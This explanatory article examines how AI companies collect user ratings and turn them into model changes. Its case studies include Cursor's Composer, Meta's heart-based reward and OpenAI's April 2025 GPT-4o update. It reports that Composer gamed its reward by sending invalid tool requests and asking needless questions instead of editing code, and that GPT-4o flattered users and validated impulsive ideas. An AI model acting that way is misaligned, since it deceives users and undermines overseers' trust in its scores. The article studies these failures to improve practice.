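Collecting more ratings doesn't help much if they come from the wrong mix of people. At the hospital, residents used the assistant often but seldom rated it, while registered nurses did so much more often. Ratings also differed by job. In cardiology, physicians rejected nine of the ten answers they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected one of 40. The physicians commented on inaccuracies and missing clinical details, but a general summary may have been enough for the nurse practitioners' work.

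Together, these cardiology staff rejected 20% of the answers they rated. If physicians had given 40 of the 50 ratings and nurse practitioners ten, with the same rejection rates, the overall rate would have been over 70% for the same assistant. Ten ratings are too few to reliably estimate physicians' views, but the example shows how much an average can depend on who gives the ratings.

Unell and colleagues also tried to predict which answers people would reject. A predictor that used only the person's job, their department and which language model had answered ranked a rejected answer as riskier than an accepted one 71.5% of the time. Adding the question raised this to only 71.9%, while the question alone gave 61.8%. If thumbs-downs rise, a team should check whether different people are rating before concluding that quality has fallen.

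Wang and colleagues say that people who give ratings tend to hold extreme opinions, and Microsoft warns in its design guidance that users with moderate views may stay silent. People who gave up on the product early are missing too. Nam and colleagues excluded anyone with ten or fewer requests to avoid counting people who were only trying the tool, but this probably also removed some who had disliked it.

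As with appeals, the most worrying gap is mistakes that users don't notice, and they may even give those wrong answers a thumbs-up. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and outside researchers, looked for conversations in which Anthropic's Claude assistant might leave people with false beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in the feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for these harms.

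Some people who sent personal messages that Claude had written later regretted it. "I should have listened to my own intuition", one wrote. If they had given the draft a thumbs-up before sending it, that rating would still count as approval. People choose whether to rate, so the above-average approval may not hold for all users. But a company that trains on ratings learns only from the users who gave them.

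### Whether feedback in conversation is useful

People often tell a chatbot what is wrong while they work with it. Researchers usually call this implicit feedback because nobody asked for a rating, though many of these remarks are as deliberate as a written correction. Nam and colleagues used a language model to detect the tone of developers' messages. They found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, which was 13 times the number of turns that had ratings. Negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one.

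Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used a broader definition of feedback and found much more of it. They annotated 109 conversations from two public collections, labelling every message after the user's first. They counted as feedback any praise, rephrased requests, requests for missing information, and statements that an answer was wrong, with or without a correction. More than half of the messages in later turns contained feedback, and most of it was negative. A polite request to label an axis on a chart would count under this definition but not in a search for emotional language.

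Finding this feedback automatically is harder. The language model that Liu and colleagues used to classify messages detected only 36% of the feedback in their annotated conversations. A company that relies on such a tool may therefore have a biased sample of remarks as well as a biased sample of ratings.

Praise can also reward bad behaviour. One of the collections came from a website where people test chatbots against each other. Many of the praised responses there complied with attempts to get around the model's safety rules. In the other collection, which came from people using a free chatbot for everyday tasks, requests that led to praise were better written than average. A company has to know what its users were trying to do before it treats their praise as a sign of quality.

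Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write two sets of replacements for answers that users had complained about, one using the complaint and the other using only the original request. They fine-tuned two small models on each set, using data from both collections, which gave four comparisons. On MT-Bench, a test of 80 short questions, the models trained on replacements informed by complaints did better in three of the four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, they did worse in all four.

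The researchers suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. A model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. On this view, training on complaints is useful, but the model learns a habit that doesn't suit every task.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) instead blame the scoring in the earlier experiments. They suspected that the AI models used to score the answers often failed to recognise a real fix.

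Researchers took 1,000 cases of negative feedback from real conversations. They tried to keep only feedback that would apply to anyone asking the same question, which removed about half of the cases they had found. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan, the correction is useful for that person but shouldn't make every pasta recipe vegan. An AI model rewrote each disputed answer twice, once with the user's feedback and once without. Another AI model then read the feedback and decided whether each version had dealt with it.

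Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that with feedback, the share of problems fixed rose from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. They then took the cases where only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked an AI judge to choose the better version without showing it the feedback. The judge chose the fixed version in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. In the rest, it chose the unfixed version or rated the two equal.

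They repeated the experiment with planted errors so that they would know the right answer. In one example, they changed a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. The table shows how often each model repaired such errors, depending on what the simulated user told it.

| Feedback given | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "Something is wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
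| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Simulated feedback indicating only that something was wrong, which is close to a thumbs-down, helped, but a full correction helped about three times as much. Feedback from real users would probably help less, since the simulated feedback was always right.

When the AI judge compared an original answer with a copy that differed only by one planted error, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. But when the large model had rewritten the answer twice and fixed the error in only one version, the judge chose the fixed version 54.6% of the time. Rewrites without feedback contained more changes of style, and the researchers think these affected the judge's choices. A company that uses an AI judge to decide whether feedback is worth collecting could therefore reject useful feedback.

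### What remains unresolved

The figures for real conversations are less certain than those for planted errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how well the AI and a human annotator agreed on whether a problem was fixed, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. Kappa was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for 63 real cases. The low agreement on real cases weakens both the increase from 70% to 89% and the finding that the judge chose only 34% of the fixed answers, because the same AI decided which answers were fixed.

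The measure also favours feedback by design, because it checks whether the new answer does what the user asked, and only one of the two versions was written with access to that request. If a customer wrongly insists that a policy covers slow leaks and the assistant gives in, that counts as fixing the problem.

Biased judges don't fully explain Liu and colleagues' results either. Before training any models, the researchers used a reward model to compare the two sets of replacement answers. On cases from the chatbot-testing website, it scored the answer written with the complaint higher only 19% of the time when it wasn't given the complaint, and 48% of the time when it was. Hiding the complaint put those answers at a disadvantage, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues would expect, but including it only brought them to roughly a tie.

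The two studies also tested different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether feedback helps fix the answer it refers to, and trained no models. Liu and colleagues tested whether training a model on such fixes improves its answers to other people's questions. Both findings could be right, since a user's complaint about how an assistant read one policy clause may help correct that answer without making the assistant better at reading policies.

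Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that training on feedback can work. They taught models to prefer a newly written answer over the one that had dissatisfied the user, instead of only imitating better answers. On WildBench, where Liu and colleagues had found that training on complaints did harm, scores rose by about three points from starting scores of 49 and 55. How a company trains on feedback may therefore matter as much as the feedback itself. But an AI judge produced those scores too, so they can't show whether AI judges are reliable.

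Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that comparing long answers on many subjects was too hard for their human annotators. An insurer's task is simpler, because a claims handler with the policy open can check whether the assistant now gets the disputed clause right.

### How to ask, and what to tell users

Microsoft advises companies to collect feedback that is meaningful to users and useful to the company. Users should be able to tell which output they are rating. If a chatbot's reply covers both an insurance policy's excess and its exclusions, a single thumbs-down could refer to either. *Feedback + Control*, a chapter of Google PAIR's guidebook for AI product designers, gives the example of someone who wants more videos about parenthood, but the recommendation system learns to show more from the same creator.

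Google PAIR favours a plain thumbs-up or thumbs-down when feedback goes straight into a model, because "meh" is hard to act on, while Microsoft also lists five-point scales and short questionnaires. Two buttons and an optional comment may be enough to find faults, but to estimate how satisfied people are, a company also needs to hear from those who think the product is only all right.

Asking customers to rate every answer is a poor way to reach them. Chang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that frequent requests can make users less satisfied. The insurer could instead ask a random sample of customers one question each month and follow up with those who don't reply. It should also compare ratings within groups, such as new and long-standing customers. Unell and colleagues suggest seeking feedback from groups that seldom give it, and Microsoft recommends adding other sources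 of data when ratings are skewed.

Google PAIR advises companies that collect implicit feedback to tell users what behaviour they log, get their permission and let them opt out. Users should also be able to change their earlier feedback or reset a personalised system, since their preferences may change.

Both companies recommend telling users what will happen to their feedback. Google PAIR compares several possible messages from a running app. "Thanks for your feedback" contains no promise. "Your feedback helps us improve future run recommendations" describes a benefit to users in general at some unspecified time, while "Your next run recommendation won't include hills" describes a specific change for one person. Google PAIR prefers messages that explain the benefit, but only if the product can deliver it on time. It also warns that a "show less of this" button may only filter what appears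 on the screen without changing the model, which will disappoint users who expect the system to learn.

The customer with the flooded kitchen cares more about the claim than about future versions of the assistant. A useful reply would be, "Thank you. A claims handler will check this answer against your policy and write to you by Friday." The insurer should send this reply only if a handler will receive the complaint.

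## Turning feedback into changes in the model

Suppose a claims handler looks into the complaint about the flooded kitchen and finds that the policy does cover burst pipes, although the assistant told the customer it didn't. The insurer can respond in several ways, from adding a sentence to the assistant's instructions to retraining the model. Simpler changes take effect sooner and are easy to undo. Retraining can correct behavior that new instructions don't fix, but it is also more likely to change things nobody complained about.

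### Six kinds of change, from cheapest to deepest

| Change | What it can fix | How soon it can take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the instructions | Tone, format, or a rule that applies to everyone | Within hours |
| Correct a reference document or the assistant's memory | Wrong or outdated facts, or one user's preferences | When the assistant next reads it |
| Add the case to the test set | Nothing directly, but it can stop the error from coming back | At the next release |
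| Fine-tune on corrected answers | Repeated mistakes for which people can write the right answer | Usually days or weeks |
| Train on preferences | Qualities that people recognise more easily than they can write them | Usually days or weeks |
| Reinforcement learning | Behaviour that people can score but not write out | Hours at the fastest, often months |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. The insurer could use it to make the assistant quote the relevant clause whenever it says a policy excludes something, starting with the next customer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on one of the company's models, system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's answers less than further training does.

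If the assistant made a mistake because it was reading last year's policy, the insurer should replace the document. Retraining the model wouldn't help, because it would still read the old policy. Similarly, the outdated wiki page behind one of Amazon's outages should be updated. A correction that applies to one person belongs in that person's file or in the assistant's memory, the notes that some products keep about each user.

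Adding the kitchen question to the test set lets the insurer check whether a fix has worked and whether the error returns in next year's model, though it doesn't change any answers itself. The insurer should keep the test cases out of its training data, because a model trained on them can pass by learning those particular answers. It should also add cases about slow leaks, which the policy excludes. Otherwise an assistant that promised cover for all water damage would pass.

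Fine-tuning on corrected answers makes sense when the assistant keeps making a mistake despite its instructions. But the model also picks up whatever else the examples have in common, such as length or tone, and any facts it learns this way will go out of date when the policy changes. The benefit also may not carry over to other tasks. When Liu and colleagues trained models on answers rewritten in response to complaints, the models mostly did better on one test and worse on another.

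Training on preferences requires only a judgment that one answer is better than another. A standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score r and assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Developers train a reward model to give responses scores that make people's actual choices as likely as possible. When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A response that leads by one point has about a 73% chance.

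Users of a product normally rate one answer at a time, so their feedback rarely comes in pairs. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta tested how much this matters. They took a public dataset of paired answers and kept only one answer from each pair, labelled as accepted or rejected. A reward model trained on these single judgments was only 3% less accurate at picking preferred answers than one trained on the pairs.

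Reinforcement learning requires only a way to score what the model does, so nobody has to supply the right answer. This suits long tasks where people can judge the outcome but couldn't write out every step. But training reinforces any behavior that raises the score, including behavior nobody meant to reward.

OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, which the company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces to a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could choose. The reward for sounding nerdy favoured metaphors about creatures. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also grew in answers without the Nerdy setting, and OpenAI found many creature words in the examples it had used to fine-tune a later model, GPT-5.5. It removed the reward and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before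 anyone found the cause, so for that model OpenAI added an instruction to its coding product to suppress mentions of goblins. Companies often need both a quick instruction for the current model and a change in training for the next one.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has its own coding model called Composer. Developers usually train such models in simulated environments, where software stands in for the user's computer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post on Cursor's website from March 2026, point out that it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. So Cursor also trains Composer on how real users respond, in a repeating cycle:

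1. The editor records how people respond to the current version of Composer. Each cycle uses billions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.
2. Software converts these responses into rewards.
3. Training calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights and updates them.
4. The new version goes through a set of automated tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse at anything.
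5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts collecting responses to it.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. Speed also makes the training more reliable, because the current version may no longer make the mistakes that users reacted to in an older one. Training on outdated feedback raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even fresh feedback is noisy, so Cursor needs large batches to make progress.

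Cursor measured the gains in an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others get the old one. Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in users' code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting levels, the number of users or the margin of error, so it's hard to judge how meaningful the first two gains are. Those two measures also seem close to the behaviour that Cursor rewards. The gains are evidence that the training had the effect Cursor intended, but don't show, for example, whether the code had fewer bugs.

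Cursor also describes two cases of reward hacking. In one, the problem involved the requests Composer writes to read a file or run a command, which must be correctly formed. At first, Cursor discarded any example with an invalid request, so these examples never counted against the model. Suppose success scores +1 and failure scores −1. If Composer completes a task three times in ten, trying it scores −0.4 on average, while sending an invalid request avoids any penalty. Composer learned to send invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

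The other case was harder to recognise as a fault. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. It began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Users sometimes need such questions, but nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking too many, and it made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor was monitoring how often Composer edited code, so it noticed the decline and changed the reward to stop it.

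Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live training but also easier to catch, because real users are trying to get something done and won't put up with a model that games its score instead. That is plausible for programmers, who often find out quickly when code doesn't work. But in both cases, Composer avoided bad scores by giving users no code to judge. Cursor treats each hack as a bug report, but it can do this only for hacks that somebody notices.

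Feedback will also become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks. In March 2026, users typically responded within an hour of an edit. A user who returns after several hours gives a clearer verdict on the finished work, but that verdict doesn't show which step went wrong. For Composer 2.5, released two months later, Cursor added a way to correct individual steps. For example, a call to a tool that doesn't exist hardly affects the final reward when it is one of hundreds of calls. So Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and measures how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next action. It then trains the model, on that step only, to match those probabilities without the hint.

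### Meta's hearts

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, and they do this for about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. Han and colleagues chose hearts over other signals partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active a week or two later. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. This is a correlation, and people who already liked the chatbot may have given more hearts.

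The researchers built a training set of one million examples. They included far more hearts than a random sample would contain, so that 100,000 of the messages had one. Each example consisted of the chatbot's message, up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. They then trained a small language model to estimate the probability p that a message would get a heart, using the binary cross-entropy loss:

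loss = −[y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

Here y is the label. If the classifier gave a message a 90% chance of getting a heart and it got one, the loss is about 0.11. If the predicted chance was 10%, the loss is about 2.3. Training lowers the average loss, and confident mistakes add the most to it. A label of 0 usually means only that the user didn't react, so the classifier learns which kinds of messages attract hearts but very little about what makes an answer bad.

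The scoring model predicted hearts well. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested that version on users. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, which users seldom give a heart.

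Meta therefore combined hearts with two other rewards. One reward model scored helpfulness, based on annotators' choices between answers, and the other penalised unsafe answers. The main model wrote four answers to each question, and training moved it towards the one that scored highest. Each run took one to two days on 256 high-end chips. Han and colleagues trained three versions with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, changing only the weight on hearts.

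They also penalised the model for drifting away from the original. In its standard form, this kind of training maximises

average reward − β · KL(new model ‖ original model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently the two models behave. To calculate it, we divide the new model's probability of giving an answer by the original model's, take the natural logarithm, and average the result over the new model's answers. An answer that has become ten times as likely contributes ln 10, or about 2.3. The number β sets the size of the penalty for each unit of divergence. The penalty is useful because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from, and a model that drifts far enough from the original may produce nonsense that scores well.

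Meta then gave each version at least one million prompts from real users. The table combines these results with results from tests on fixed sets of prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
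| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are so rare, a 28% rise means about 280 more per million messages. The moderate version's gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to almost 19%. The interval should probably be wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although some presumably came from the same people.

Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the scores have no natural zero. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a better idea of their size. The aggressive version scored 0.25 lower than the baseline, and the formula predicts that annotators would prefer the better of two answers that far apart about 56% of the time. The moderate version scored 0.07 lower, which corresponds to about 52%. These losses are modest, but the paper's introduction still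 overstates the result when it says the training raised hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The rate of safety violations was measured on prompts designed to provoke them, so it would be much lower in ordinary use.

Both versions trained on hearts were more cheerful. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The aggressive version also started saying goodbye for no reason, with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye after every message. Even the moderate version once replied to a greeting partway through a conversation by saying how nice it had been to chat.

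People tend to leave a heart at the end of a good conversation, so messages in the training data containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The model learned to produce farewells, which had been a sign that a conversation had gone well. The drift penalty does little to prevent this, because the original model already said goodbye sometimes. An increase from 0.72% to 2.8% of answers can add as little as 0.02 to the KL term. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

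Han and colleagues added the rewards for hearts and helpfulness together, so a model could offset a less helpful answer by making it more likely to get a heart. Instead, they suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in April 2025. Engineers test many small changes separately and combine the promising ones into a new version. They fine-tune the model on examples of ideal answers, then use reinforcement learning with several rewards for answers that are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The relative weights of these rewards shape how the model behaves.

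The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to ChatGPT's memory and more recent data. The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that OpenAI then tried a handful of candidates on some of its users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from a candidate called HH and were more likely to come back every day when using it.

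OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, which it calls a "vibe check". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gave a milder account, in which some testers said the model "felt" slightly off but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI went ahead with the release because the model's numbers were good, despite its testers' unease.

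The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it answered that the idea "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

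That version also had problems. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included the one OpenAI was restoring. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was in use for less than a week, so it can't account for most of a pattern they trace through the spring and summer. It is also hard to know how many of these crises would have happened anyway.

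It is still unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer and more cautious account on May 2, OpenAI gave an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory made it worse in some cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams concluded more simply that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

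To settle the question, OpenAI would have to train the same model again without the ratings reward and compare the two versions. Neither account mentions such an experiment. If the March version was already too flattering, the reward added in April can't be the whole explanation, though OpenAI had used ratings in training before.

Ratings in general deserve suspicion. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, suggests that sycophancy is likely when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. An annotator can judge a stranger's business plan with some detachment, but the person who wrote the plan, and perhaps put their savings into it, may give a thumbs-down to an honest answer.

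### How the companies weighed and checked the feedback

Cursor, Meta and OpenAI all kept the promise to learn from user feedback by using it to change their models. Whether the models improved depended on how much weight the company gave the feedback and whether it had other ways to notice a problem.

Of the three, only Meta published an experiment that changed the weight on user feedback and held the other weights constant. When Meta tripled the weight on hearts, the gain in hearts roughly tripled, so a company that looked only at hearts would have chosen the higher weight. But the loss in helpfulness also grew, to about three and a half times its earlier size.

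OpenAI made a similar mistake with HH. It trained the model partly on ratings, then tested it partly by counting ratings, so an answer that flattered people into clicking thumbs-up scored well in both training and testing. Meta found its problem by reading answers, counting goodbyes, and scoring helpfulness with a model trained on annotators' judgments. Cursor tracked how often Composer edited code. These checks worked because they didn't depend on the signal that had gone wrong. OpenAI's testers were also an independent check, but the company went with the user data over their judgment.

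Cursor's faster release cycle lets it replace a bad version within hours, while OpenAI took about four days from the start of its release to the start of its rollback. But that cycle leaves no time to spend a week trying out each version, so Cursor relies on automated tests, which can miss a problem that builds up slowly over many versions.

The insurer would face the same problem if it trained its assistant on customers' ratings. Customers tend to like hearing that their policy covers the damage, whether or not it does. The assistant would learn to promise cover, and its ratings would rise until customers tried to claim. The insurer would find this out earlier if claims handlers checked a sample of the new version's answers against the policies before release. It should also let the handlers block the release if ratings rise but accuracy falls.

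### What has changed since

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when user tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let users volunteer to try a model early. Outside experts quoted by Fortune (2025) doubted that small fixes would be enough and thought companies would need to make larger changes to how they develop and train models.

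OpenAI did change the training for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It scored answers for sycophancy in conversations similar to real ones and used the score as a reward. On a fixed set of test messages, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. These improvements are large, but OpenAI measured them with its own way of scoring sycophancy. If the scoring in training and testing missed the same subtle kinds of flattery, the model could keep them and still score well.

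According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and, in sensitive conversations, cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. It also added new sets of test conversations for the October 2025 version, including one on emotional reliance.

The commercial reasons to please users remain. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it has changed how it uses feedback and cares more about long-term usefulness than about whether people liked an answer in the moment, but that it still looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. HH had done well on the daily measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff in a memo that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The memo linked to a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

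Some users had complained that GPT-5 was colder, and GPT-4o stayed available for months. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy, according to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026).

Evidence about newer models is mixed and mostly informal. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, users say ChatGPT is as sycophantic as ever, although the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes research from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M in which chatbots first rejected an obvious falsehood, such as that the Earth is flat, but gave in after a user insisted several times. The University of Cincinnati says companies have made substantial changes since that study.

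OpenAI has also developed a check that uses real conversations but doesn't rely on whether users approved of the responses. Before releasing a model, the company replays earlier conversations, has the new model write its own responses, and counts how often they show each kind of bad behaviour. OpenAI tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from users who allow their data to be used for improving models. The Decoder reports that, for GPT-5.4, the researchers finalized their predictions before looking at real usage. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, among behaviours that became at least 1.5 times as common or as rare after release, the replay correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. Predictions based on a set of deliberately difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

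A replay of this kind might have caught HH's flattery before release if someone had thought to count it. It would be less useful for detecting effects that build up over time, because the users in the replayed conversations were responding to an older model. Their messages can't show how people would behave after weeks of talking to the new one.

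## Why user feedback often changes nothing

Cursor, Meta and OpenAI train their own models, so they can use a thumbs-down to change a model's weights. Many companies with a feedback button can't do that, and some may not use the feedback at all.

Suppose the hypothetical insurer's assistant misreads one policy clause in 100 claims a month. Staff correct 70 of these drafts, and the corrected text goes into the customers' files. After a year, staff have corrected the same mistake 840 times, and 360 other customers have received wrong decisions. Those who pressed "report a problem" got a thank-you message. The assistant still misreads the clause, even though the insurer has a reviewer for every decision and a feedback button on every page. Adding one sentence to the assistant's instructions might have fixed the problem.

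A feedback button can be worse than no button if nobody reads the reports. Users waste time writing them, and a customer who has sent one may not complain to someone who could act on the problem. The company can also point to the button when a buyer asks whether the product learns from people.

### The MIT NANDA study

The best-known source for this criticism is *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from Project NANDA, a group that grew out of the MIT Media Lab and develops technology for AI agents. For the report, Challapally, Pease and colleagues reviewed over 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences. They concluded that the main obstacle for businesses is that most generative AI systems "do not retain feedback, adapt to context, or improve over time".

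Some of the people they interviewed did complain about this. "It's useful the first week, but then it just repeats the same mistakes," one buyer said. A corporate lawyer praised ChatGPT's first drafts but said it didn't remember clients' preferences or learn from earlier edits. The lawyer's complaint is partly about memory, which a product can provide without retraining. The interviews also show only what users noticed, and the researchers didn't follow any corrections to find out what companies did with them.

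The press paid more attention to another claim, that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. Kahn (2025) reported in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* that the claim drove many technology shares sharply lower. The figure seems to come from a chart about AI tools made for a specific task. In it, 60% of organisations had investigated such tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully implemented one. The 95% therefore includes the 80% that never ran a pilot.

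Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, points out that a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. In *Is it worrying that 95% of AI enterprise projects fail?*, the software engineer Goedecke (2025) calculates a success rate of 8.3% among all the organisations that investigated a tool. He adds that large IT projects of any kind often fail.

The report also defines success in two ways. A note to the chart requires a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, while the appendix requires only that a tool is in use after the pilot and has measurable results. A tool that saved a little time could meet only the second definition. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) quotes the Wharton professor Kevin Werbach, who read the document several times and wrote of the 95%, "I still can't understand where it comes from". If the chart is based on the 52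 interviews, as Wiblin and Goedecke suspect, the 5% represents two or three organisations.

The authors also had an interest in the conclusion. Their report recommends AI agents with lasting memory and names NANDA's own technology as part of the solution. Wiblin says all four authors were developing or selling technology of this kind, and that the report didn't disclose a conflict of interest. Raynovich's firm, Futuriom, has an opposing interest, since it maintains a database of companies' AI projects that he admits favours successes.

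The 95% figure is too unreliable to use. The claim about feedback doesn't depend on it, but the study's evidence for that claim is also weak. When asked what most often stopped pilots from growing, respondents ranked unwillingness to adopt new tools first and concerns about output quality second. Failure to learn wasn't among the five obstacles in that chart, though "It doesn't learn from our feedback" appears in another chart about using AI for core work. The study is reasonable evidence that some users are frustrated, but it can't show how often companies ignore feedback.

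### How many teams change the model

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, provide better evidence. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams whose AI agents were in use or in a pilot, and surveyed people working on 86 other such systems.

Of the 20 teams interviewed, 14 used models without changing the weights. Five fine-tuned a model, three of them only for some clients, and one used a model trained with reinforcement learning. The paper's headline figure of 70% for teams that don't tune weights comes from these 20 interviews, not the larger survey.

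So at most six of the 20 teams could have trained a model on their users' corrections. The number may be lower, because some teams fine-tuned to teach the model about a particular business. Speed may have been another reason to tune weights, since three of the four teams whose agents had to respond within a strict time limit did so.

The teams came partly from the researchers' professional networks and were mostly in the Americas. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Still, the study shows that even teams that had put an agent into use normally left the model's weights unchanged.

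### Why corrections go unused

One reason is that the product often runs on another company's model. Of the 20 teams, 17 used closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Some developers let customers fine-tune them, but teams told Pan and colleagues that this takes a lot of work and has to be repeated when the model changes. If the insurer fine-tuned its assistant on six months of corrections and a much better model came out the next week, it would have to give up the better model, lose the corrections or pay to train again. Two teams said existing models already did what they needed.

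Promises about data can also prevent training. In the survey, 69% of agents retrieved confidential data. One team that handles medical records has a contract that stops the model's provider from training on them. Buyers often want such limits. "I can't risk client data mixing with someone else's model," one told Challapally and colleagues. But buyers in the same interviews also wanted products that improve over time. A vendor can satisfy both wishes by keeping each client's corrections in that client's own instructions and documents, but not by training one shared model on everyone's corrections.

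Often nobody is responsible for the corrections. At the insurer, customer service receives the reports but can't edit the assistant's instructions. The engineers can edit them but don't know the policies, and the claims handlers know the policies but never see the reports. There is little direct evidence of how common this is. *AlphaEval* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, includes a survey of 27 companies with AI products, 19 of which left testing to developers as a side task. Such companies may well have nobody assigned to study complaints either.

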